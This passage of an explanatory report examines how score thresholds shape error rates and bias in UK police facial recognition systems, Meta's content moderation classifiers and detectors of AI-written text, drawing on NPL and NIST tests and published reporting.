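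Whether the forces were right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the two percentages don't show. Suppose first that police photographs were as good as NPL's and that the higher threshold performed as 0.90 did in the test. A 14% match rate would then mean that the right person was in the database in about 15% of searches. Of the 42 possible matches lost per 100 searches, about 41 would have been strangers and only about one would have been the right person.

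But real police photographs are worse than that. NPL warns that scores change with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a warning from Scotland's biometrics commissioner that many custody images are too poor for effective matching. When the photograph is blurred, the right person may get a low score too, and a strict threshold will then leave them out of the results. In that case the forces may have lost many good leads.

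The police could resolve this by comparing how many suspects investigators confirmed per 1,000 searches before, during and after the change. Wilding and Boffey report only the number of possible matches, which includes strangers as well as useful leads. A setting that returned a possible match in every search would therefore score highest, even if every match were a stranger.

The current threshold is also unclear. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was. According to the Home Office summary, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when they are in the database. NPL's table shows a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, which suggests that the police setting is in that range. At 0.80 in the test, the FPIR was 3.0% for Asian women, 5.3% for Asian men and 9.9% for Black women, against almost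 zero for White people of both sexes. The bias was therefore not very limited, although the summary describes it as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" at the police setting.

### The arguments over a low threshold

The police and Home Office argue that the software only suggests candidates. A trained operator looks at each possible match, an investigating officer checks it again, and police must find other evidence before they act. If those checks work, a wrong candidate wastes a few minutes of an operator's time, while hiding a correct one may prevent a conviction. The cost rule then favours a low threshold. Grother made the same argument in the Amazon dispute.

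There is evidence that the searches are useful. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the technology and typically minutes with it. It also describes the case of Craig Walters. Police ran CCTV images through face recognition and arrested him within 48 hours of an attack on a woman, and he received a life sentence. These examples support using face searches, but they don't show how many such cases a higher threshold would have lost.

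Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that false matches also waste police time. Human review has another weakness, because the software searches 19 million photographs for the strangers who look most like the suspect, so the operator has to reject the people who are easiest to mistake for the suspect.

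According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but it depends on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes, and it excludes people whom police questioned but didn't arrest. Russell Webster, who runs a website on crime and drugs policy, reports that retrospective face recognition (searching with images taken earlier) played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

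### What the inspectors found

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check whether the safeguards worked and whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The inspectors' report came out in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, summarises the main findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some did too little to corroborate a match, and in a few cases officers relied on one too heavily and took inappropriate action. Operators also searched with blurred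 photographs and images containing several faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the case for a low threshold more than NPL's error rates do. The Home Office had defended the setting by pointing to human review, which Jones said in March 2026 had "always been in place". If some investigators don't know the rule, a false match does more harm than wasting a few minutes of an operator's time, and the best threshold is higher than the police assumed. How much higher depends on how often the review fails. Bot Mutiny gives no rate, and "a small number of cases" could describe a review process that works well nearly all the time.

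Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on face recognition, welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it alarming that officers were treating results as evidence. She also said that police were failing to log their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. The inspectors wanted stronger national standards and a clearer legal framework, which the government had said earlier that month it intended to introduce.

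UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures cited in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software. The 74% rate is much closer to the 56% that the NPCC recorded at the lower threshold than to the 14% at the higher one. Unless the inspectors counted searches differently, this fits the other signs that police are using a low threshold.

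### The replacement

Some of the bias comes from old software. The Home Office last upgraded the search in 2021. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the highest rate, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 version.

The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers and method. Idemia's algorithm uses a different scoring scale. Every correct match scored at least 3981, and no wrong match scored above 3051. Any threshold from 3052 to 3981 therefore found everyone and returned no wrong matches, so no group did worse than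 another.

Group differences return outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, the overall FPIR is 5%, and people under 42 get significantly more false matches than older people. At 7727, the software finds 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. Jones told Parliament in December 2025 that the new system "can be used with no statistically significant bias", but that depends on keeping the threshold within the range.

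Idemia's new algorithm looks fairer than Cognitec's old one when the two are compared at similar overall false positive identification rates (FPIR). At its 0.80 threshold, Cognitec's overall FPIR is 2.7%, with 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At a threshold of 2212, Idemia's is 2.0%, with 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, and NPL found no significant group differences in false matches at that setting. In the bell-curve model, the distance between the averages for Black and White women falls from at least 1.6 standard deviations with Cognitec to about 0.5 with Idemia. This improvement comes from the software, and no choice of threshold for the old system could have achieved it.

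In March 2026 the new system was not yet in use, and Jones said police would test it operationally in the coming months before any decision on introducing it nationally. Jones's answer did not include a threshold. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. Blurred police photographs will probably cause some correct matches to score below 3981, the lowest score for a correct match among the volunteers. Forces would then have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had in 2024.

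## Does a threshold tested on one face recognition system hold for another?

A threshold tested on one face recognition system usually doesn't hold for another, because each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. Cognitec's thresholds lie between 0 and 1 and Idemia's run into the thousands, so the two are hard to confuse. Mistakes are more likely when two scales look alike. Essex Police in England, for example, justified its use of face recognition with a threshold of 0.6 that came from a test of another company's software.

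### The same number on different scales

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs many developers' algorithms on the same photographs. An annex to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) lists the thresholds at which each algorithm reaches a chosen false positive identification rate (FPIR) in searches for White men who were absent from a database of 1.6 million mugshots. These algorithms are old, but they show that a threshold means little unless the software is named.

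| Algorithm | Threshold for an FPIR of 30% | Threshold for an FPIR of 0.3% | FPIR at a threshold of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camvi 1 | 0.733 | 0.818 | over 30% |
| Camvi 3 | 0.452 | 0.582 | under 0.3% |
| Anke 002 | 0.498 | 0.622 | 0.3% to 3% |
| Ayonix 0 | 0.954 | 0.986 | over 30% |
| Alchera 0 | 49.5 | 61.6 | over 30% |

Camvi 1 and Camvi 3 come from the same company, but a customer who switched between them and left the threshold at 0.6 would have changed the false positive rate by a factor of more than 100.

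### The arithmetic of database size

Even with the same software, a threshold gives different results on databases of different sizes. Suppose the chance of a false match is f each time the software compares two different people. If the comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs returns at least one wrong person with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to N × f as long as the result is small.

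The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tests the software that Essex uses. Volunteers walked past street cameras about 4,000 times while the software compared them with 180,000 photographs of other people. At a threshold of 55, 0.17% of these walks set off a false alert (seven in total), or roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons. NPL therefore expects one false alert per 5,700 passers-by when the watchlist has 18,000 photographs, and one per 57,000 when it has 1,800. If police could use the 19 million photographs in the Police National Database as a watchlist, about 17% of passers-by would set off a false alert.

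The rule is only approximate. NIST's Patrick Grother told Computer Weekly that some developers don't build a search out of separate one-to-one comparisons.

Essex Police mixed up two of these figures. On its website, the force says the likelihood of a false alert is less than 0.2%, which it equates with fewer than one per 57,000 faces. But 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage applies to the watchlist of 180,000, and the ratio applies to the watchlist of 1,800.

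### Where Essex got its threshold

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024. Cameras film people in the street, and the software compares their faces with a watchlist, which averages about 2,000 people in Essex. It alerts officers when a match scores above the threshold. British public bodies must by law consider how their policies affect different groups. In its equality assessment, the force wrote that it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", where false positive rates were fair across all groups.

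Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* traced this figure to a test of NEC's NeoFace, which the London and South Wales forces use. Essex had bought software from Corsight, and the force did not explain why it had relied on a test of a different algorithm. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, called the assessment "clearly inadequate" and a cut-and-paste exercise.

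Mansfield (2023) reported the NeoFace test in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, written for NPL, and summarised the results at 0.6 because that was NEC's default threshold. False positives showed no significant imbalance between groups at 0.6 or above, but at 0.58 and 0.56 significantly more Black people had false positives. Essex had therefore used another product's default threshold as its standard of fairness.

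The force then used a lower threshold. Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the deployments, states in a revised *Equality impact assessment* that the threshold has been 55 throughout, on a scale of 1 to 100. Before the launch, the force had tried the software on its own officers at 45 and recorded no false positives. Setting the threshold at 55 was meant to add a margin of safety, but in January 2025 the force still had not done any "formal or detailed" testing, according to Computer Weekly.

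The borrowed number turned out to be close. NPL ran Corsight's software on the same videos Mansfield used. At 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, NeoFace found 89% of the people on the watchlist and made one false alert per 6,000 people. At 55, Corsight's software also found 89%, and its false alerts work out at about one per 10,000 people for a watchlist of that size. At 60, it found 87% and made fewer false alerts. If Essex had followed its assessment literally, it would have been slightly stricter than the forces that used NeoFace. But nobody in Essex could have known that in 2024, and the same mistake would have had much worse results with some of the algorithms in NIST's table.

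The assessment also relied on a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which Corsight attributed to a NIST test. Jennings explains that this is the gap between the false match rates for Black women (0.0011) and White women (0.0005) at a threshold where one in 1,000 comparisons between White men gives a false match. These rates can't apply on the street, because with a watchlist of 2,000 they would produce false alerts for about 89% of the Black women and 63% of the White women who walked past. Essex must be using a far stricter threshold, so the differential is weak evidence about fairness there.

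Computer Weekly found nothing in NIST's public data to support the 0.0006 figure. In those data, Corsight's algorithm had a false match rate 113 times as high for the worst-off group as for the best-off group, which placed it 22nd. The ratio for the leading algorithm, from Idemia, was 5.

### Photographs and crowds

Jennings describes the four false alerts that Essex recorded before it paused deployments in August 2025. The first, in October 2024, came after staff loaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. One of the three alerts in August 2025 also came from a tiny image, which the system should have rejected. Another came from a reasonable image and scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The remaining alert came from a large, sharp photograph of a missing child in profile and scored 75.46.

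A threshold of 63 would have prevented the alert at 55.19 but not the one at 75.46. A police force that read only NPL's report might think 63 was safe, because no false alert in NPL's test scored above 61. NPL used frontal photographs taken to the police standard for custody images, and its results don't cover a child's face in profile.

The number of false alerts also depends on who walks past the camera. At NPL's rate, the 2.59 million faces that Essex scanned before the pause would have produced about 50 false alerts. The actual number was much lower, most likely because of the make-up of the crowds. Black people were 28% of NPL's volunteers but set off six of the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, and White people set off none. If Essex's crowds resembled the national population, which Mansfield gives as 81% White and 4% Black, the expected number drops to about nine. This estimate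 is rough, because the group averages imply that a single Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts.

### Two evaluations of the same software

Essex commissioned two studies of Corsight's software, both published in March 2026. NPL reran its 2022 footage of 401 volunteers, filmed in London and Cardiff.

| Threshold | Watchlist members found | False alerts in the test | Expected rate, 18,000 photographs | Expected rate, 1,800 photographs |
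| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

NPL judged the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63. At 50, Black women had significantly more false alerts than other groups. Their expected rate was one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and one in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800. National police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000, so NPL called the software inequitable at 50 with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one.

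Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran the other study in February 2025. They sent 188 actors past police vans in use in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the software found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for White people, a statistically significant difference.

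Both figures are for a threshold of 55, so the threshold can't explain the gap of 39 percentage points between them. Moving the threshold from 45 to 63 changed NPL's result by only 11 points. Chance also explains little of the gap. If only half of the actors were on the watchlist and each walked past once, chance would rarely have changed the Cambridge figure by more than ten points.

The software version may have contributed. NPL tested Apollo 4, but Jennings does not name the version used in the Cambridge test. Essex asked Corsight for improvements after seeing the Cambridge results and received NPL's report three months later. It is unclear from the force's account whether NPL tested the software before or after any changes. Upgrades can make a large difference. Mansfield notes that earlier versions of NeoFace found about 72% of people, while the version in the 2022 test found 89%, although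 these figures come from different trials.

The setting is probably the largest cause of the difference. NPL's footage came from five bright summer days, while the Cambridge actors walked through a town centre in February. NPL's watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, and its volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. Even under these conditions, the share of people found ranged from 84% to 93% between days.

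A small experiment by Essex also suggests that the setting matters. After the false alert in October 2024, the force replayed that day's footage from Southend at a threshold of 40. It got nine alerts instead of five, and the four new ones appeared to be for people on the watchlist, though the reviewers weren't certain. If they were right, the live system had found four of the eight people it could have found at 40. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lost only six people in 100. Correct matches apparently score lower on the streets of Essex than they did in NPL's footage. Running Apollo 4 on the Cambridge footage, if the researchers kept it, would separate the effect of the setting from that of the software.

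### One study found bias and the other did not

The two studies disagree less about ethnicity than their conclusions suggest. In NPL's run at a threshold of 55, the software found 90.8% of Black people and 87.6% of White people. In the bell-curve model used earlier for the police database, that gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations. The same shift would produce a gap of seven percentage points near a hit rate of 50%, because more people score close to the threshold there. Cambridge found a gap of about ten points. Poorer conditions could therefore have widened the gap without any change in the software.

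NPL's finding of no significant difference is also fragile. At a threshold of 40 the gap was the same 3.2 points, but NPL found it significant because results varied less from person to person. At 55 the software found 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of White men. That difference is about three times its standard error, but it is the largest among 15 possible pairs of groups, and the largest of 15 will often look large by chance. Part of the difference also comes from the setting, since more of the Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results.

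False alerts are more worrying for the public. Jennings writes that the Cambridge study found no disparity in them. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, though Black people made up only a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If the software had misidentified Black people and others at the same rate, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. Both accounts could be true if some of the six errors occurred at thresholds below 55.

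### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the ICO, which wanted the force to reduce the risks before resuming. The force's spokesperson said it paused because of the potential bias in the Cambridge results.

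During the pause, Essex raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist photographs. Corsight told the force that it had reduced the difference between groups, but neither study tested this claim by comparing the software before and after. An update that alters the scores would make the existing tests of the 55 threshold out of date. Jennings calls any threshold "bespoke to the specific software".

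The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, but Essex Police kept it at 55. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites advice from Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. Taylor thought that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile.

These percentages are hard to compare because the first is a share of the wanted people who walk past, and the second is a share of everybody else. The second also matches NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, about 90 times as many as Essex uses. With Essex's watchlist, the increase is about one false alert per 39,000 people. Over all the deployments before the pause, a threshold of 51 would have added about seven correct alerts. It would also have added 66 false alerts at NPL's rates, or about five if false alerts had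 stayed as rare as Essex's records suggest. Taylor's conclusion is reasonable if the number is 66, but doubtful if it is about five.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* repeats figures from a company announcement: 22 deployments, 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and no false matches. If officers recognised every false alert, the true rate of false matches is probably below one in 118,000 faces. The force's log, however, lists one "incorrect intervention", on a day with no incorrect alerts. Like the results of Amazon's tests, these figures omit how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The Cambridge result suggests it could be about half.

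Kent Police now plans to adopt neighbouring Essex's software, policies and test evidence. Watkin (2026) writes in the force's *Equality impact assessment* that "one algorithm is not the same as the next" and that the force will consider a threshold of 0.55. Kent has a better case for borrowing a threshold than Essex had, because the threshold comes from the same product. Kent would still need to check that threshold with its own cameras, photographs and crowds.

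### Comparing algorithms at a fixed false positive rate

Because algorithms score on different scales, NIST finds the threshold for each one that gives the same FPIR, such as 0.3%, and then compares how many people they miss. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms in the current results all miss fewer than 1% of people at an FPIR of 0.3%. The same method works for any system that produces scores, including the guard models that screen chatbots.

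The method is fair to developers, but a buyer who keeps the default threshold may get neither of those error rates, because the default could be much looser or stricter than NIST's threshold. A low miss rate in NIST's table shows that some threshold works well on NIST's photographs, but the developer may ship the product with a different one.

A single false positive rate can also hide differences between groups, and a buyer who looks only at the headline ranking won't see them. In the 2019 annex, NIST set each threshold using White men, a choice it called arbitrary, and then plotted other groups' error rates at the same threshold.

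Buyers can apply NIST's method to their own database and cameras, using volunteers to measure misses. They would have to repeat this whenever the software, the cameras or the size of the database changed substantially. They would also have to choose the false alert rate carefully. The police guideline of one false alert per 1,000 people applies to any software, but at that rate Essex would have had about 2,600 false alerts before the pause, alongside 350 correct ones.

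## What happens when the cutoff of a content classifier is moved?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved the cutoffs of its content classifiers in both directions. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, it lowered them so that its software would remove more posts and comments from the region. In January 2025 it announced that it would raise them to reduce wrongful removals.

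### Lower cutoffs in October 2023

Meta's software normally removed an Instagram comment as hostile only if it scored at least 80%. Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta’s platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, writes that Meta lowered this cutoff to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the same percentages and credits the Wall Street Journal. The exact figures are second-hand, but the change itself is well established, because Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments. The BBC's article, *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, also draws on leaked documents, though it gives no percentages.

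According to Ynetnews, the 40% cutoff worked well enough elsewhere, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson reportedly said that more comments there broke the rules, so the company needed a lower cutoff to match the results in other places. If the reported cutoffs of 40% and 25% are right, a comment that scored 30% stayed up if it came from Egypt but not if it came from Gaza. Some employees were angry, and one engineer warned internally of "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". *Digital Suppression During War* (2023), by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, attributes much of the excessive removal of Palestinian content to the 25% cutoff.

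Meta's reason has some merit, because the same score can correspond to a different chance that a comment is hostile when the mix of comments changes. If the odds that a comment is hostile rise sixfold, a comment that used to have a 40% chance of being hostile now has an 80% chance (odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 1). A comment that used to have a 25% chance would need a twelvefold rise to reach 80%. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments but doesn't make clear whether this means hostile comments or all comments. If the hostile share rose that much, a cutoff of 40% was about as strict as 80% had been before the war, and 25% was somewhat looser. If only the total number of comments rose, this defence fails. It also assumes that Meta's scores were real probabilities and that harmless comments looked the same as before. The second assumption is doubtful because many people were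 writing about killings and Hamas for innocent reasons.

Even a correct adjustment would have left harmless Palestinian commenters worse off than harmless Egyptian ones, because more of the Palestinians' comments would have scored above the cutoff. Meta was trying to equalise how much hostile content remained, while its critics wanted it to apply the same cutoff to everyone. A single cutoff wouldn't have guaranteed equal treatment either. Shtaya reports that Meta had not used its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments, for lack of data. If no classifier scored Hebrew comments, lowering the cutoff from 80% to 40% would not have affected them.

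The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, disclosed that Meta had also made a broader change, lowering its classifiers' cutoffs for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza in any language. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the Gaza hospital. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, and no person reviewed either decision. The Board thought the lower cutoff might have contributed to the removal. But the software rejected the appeal because the classifier's score indicated "a high confidence level". It might therefore have removed the video at the old cutoff too, so the case is stronger evidence of a lack of human review than of a bad cutoff.

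By 11 December 2023, two months after the attack, Meta had still not restored the old cutoffs for posts. It later told the BBC that it had reversed its wartime policy changes, but did not say when.

People outside Meta could not tell how many harmless posts the lower cutoffs removed. In December 2023, Human Rights Watch published 1,050 cases of suppressed content, all but one involving peaceful support for Palestine. It had asked the public to send in cases and warned that they might not reflect the overall pattern. The cases show that Meta made many mistakes, but not how often it made them or which ones the old cutoffs would have prevented. Human Rights Watch complained that Meta published no error rates for its automated systems.

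### Higher cutoffs in 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed content. He called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff". For less severe violations, Meta would mostly wait for a user to report the content before acting.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and says that mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Raising the cutoffs was only one cause. Meta also turned off some systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information and sometimes required several layers of review.

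Over the same period, users saw more violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table includes figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | Users shared more of it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
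| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, though some of the rise came from the way reviewers labelled the samples rather than from the higher cutoffs. The clearest evidence of the trade-off comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed an increase in violent content on Facebook to "changes we made to reduce mistakes".

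Meta led its account of the first results with the halving of mistakes, while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* led with the increase in harmful content and accused Meta of spinning the results as a victory. Both accounts were accurate. Violent content rose that quarter by two or three views in every 10,000. Whether that increase was justified depends on how many wrongful removals the change prevented, and Meta gave that reduction only as a percentage.

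### Counting mistakes only among removed posts

The fall in mistakes doesn't show that Meta's classifiers got better, because neither of the measures behind it includes posts that stayed up. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of the content Meta has acted on, and that precision is the share that really broke the rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Meta combines precision with the number of removals to estimate total mistakes.

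A higher cutoff will therefore usually improve both measures even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, a platform that moved from the loose cutoff to the strict one could truthfully announce that it had cut mistakes by 98%. It would also leave up 30 harmful messages instead of five, and neither measure would reflect that increase.

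Judging by Meta's own figures, fewer removals may explain much of its improvement. Its estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, and by mid-2026 precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If precision in the United States rose from 85% to 91% while mistakes fell by 75%, total removals would have fallen by nearly 60%, and most of the content no longer removed would have been content that Meta was right to remove. This is only an illustration, because the precision figures are global and the 75% is for the United States, but Meta did report acting on less content in many policy areas.

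The choice of denominator also affects how serious the mistakes look. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that about one in ten removals was wrong, but that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second figure is close to a false positive rate. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, and a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion pieces.

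To find misses, a platform has to check content that it didn't remove. Facebook (2019) described labelling a sample of the content people see to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. This estimate, called prevalence, includes violations that nobody detected or reported. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric, because the share of violations its software found before users reported them doesn't measure what the company is missing.

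Measuring prevalence is expensive because violations are rare and people are expensive to employ as labellers. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about seven violations. Distinguishing 0.07% from 0.09% would take at least 150,000 labelled views each quarter. Pinterest deals with both problems by using machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

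Because harmful content is rare, its measured prevalence is also very sensitive to labelling errors. If the true prevalence is 0.07% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, the measured prevalence will be about 0.17%. A small change in reviewers' training can therefore produce a large apparent rise in harmful content, as Meta says happened in late 2025. In March 2026 Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence, so the figures for 2026 may not be comparable with earlier ones.

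Prevalence also differs from a miss rate because it can rise when people post more harmful content, even if the software catches the same share of it as before. It counts views rather than posts, so a video that a million people watch has a million times the weight of a threat that only its target reads. To estimate the effect of moving a cutoff, a platform would have to score the same sample of posts, including those it left up, and count both kinds of error at the old and new cutoffs.

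### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and universities use another kind of content classifier, which scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Here a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. If 1,000 students each hand in an essay they wrote themselves, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag 10 of the essays, and one with a rate of 5% will wrongly flag 50.

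Suppose another 100 students hand in essays written by AI, and the detector catches 80 of them at the strict setting and 90 at the loose one. If the university chooses the loose setting, it catches 10 more cheats and accuses 40 more innocent students.

False accusations also accumulate over the course of a degree. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then face a false accusation, but some of them would face several.

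*RAID* (2024), a benchmark for such detectors, found that many had high false positive rates at commonly used cutoffs, often over 10% for those based on neural networks. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces its figures for the share of human-written texts that each detector wrongly flags:

| Detector | Cutoff 0.25 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
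| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| RADAR | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a cutoff of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT would wrongly flag 232 of the 1,000 honest students, and Binoculars would flag none. But Binoculars may also miss most AI writing at that cutoff, so these counts don't show that it is the better detector. The Binoculars score is a ratio of two measures of how predictable the text is to language models, so 0.5 has no special meaning on its scale.

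RAID solved this by comparing detectors at the same false positive rate, as NIST does with face recognition products. To find each detector's cutoff, it started at 0.5 and moved in steps, halving the step and reversing direction whenever it overshot, until the false positive rate was within 0.05 percentage points of the target. *Who Writes What* uses the same approach with a rate of 5%. That rate is acceptable for ranking detectors, but a university that adopted it would accuse 50 of the 1,000 honest students. *NormDetect* (2026) compares seventeen detectors at 0.1%, a rate at which the university would accuse one.

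Researchers often test commercial detectors at the vendor's own setting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its open detectors to a false positive rate of 1% but used the verdicts of Pangram 4, a paid product, unchanged. This shows what customers get, but it makes detectors harder to compare. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) scored three commercial products at a cutoff of 0.5. Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai detected a higher share of AI text but also flagged more human text, as a looser cutoff would. Its lower score may therefore reflect its cutoff more than its ability to tell AI text from human text.

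Current products do much better on human writing than most of the detectors in RAID's table. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent language models, and both products classified every text correctly. But with only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean wrongly flagging 15 of the 1,000 honest students.

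*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows how much a customer can change the error rates of GPTZero and Pangram. It tested both on admissions essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them. GPTZero labels each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and reports low, medium or high confidence. It labeled very few of these essays "AI". Accepting lower confidence raised its false positive rate slightly, and counting "Mixed" as AI raised it a little more. Doing both raised it about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "Mixed" counted as AI.

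A university that treats "Mixed" as evidence of cheating therefore can't rely on the low error rate for the "AI" label. It might still have a reason to look at "Mixed" results, because a student who gets AI to write half an essay may never trigger the stricter label. The products can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. Even with "Mixed" counted as AI, GPTZero classified 108 of them as human. The comparison can't show which product was right, but an editor checking one of those 108 articles would have reached a different conclusion about the writer depending on which product they had bought.

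If a detector reports scores, a university could set its own cutoff by choosing one that gives a target false positive rate on essays known to be written by people. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), which sets its cutoffs this way, notes that the false positive rate on new texts may differ from the target. With 1,000 essays and a target of 1%, chance alone could put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The difference could be larger if the new students write differently from those in the sample, for example because English is not their first language.

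## How does the default cutoff of a chatbot safety filter change its measured performance?

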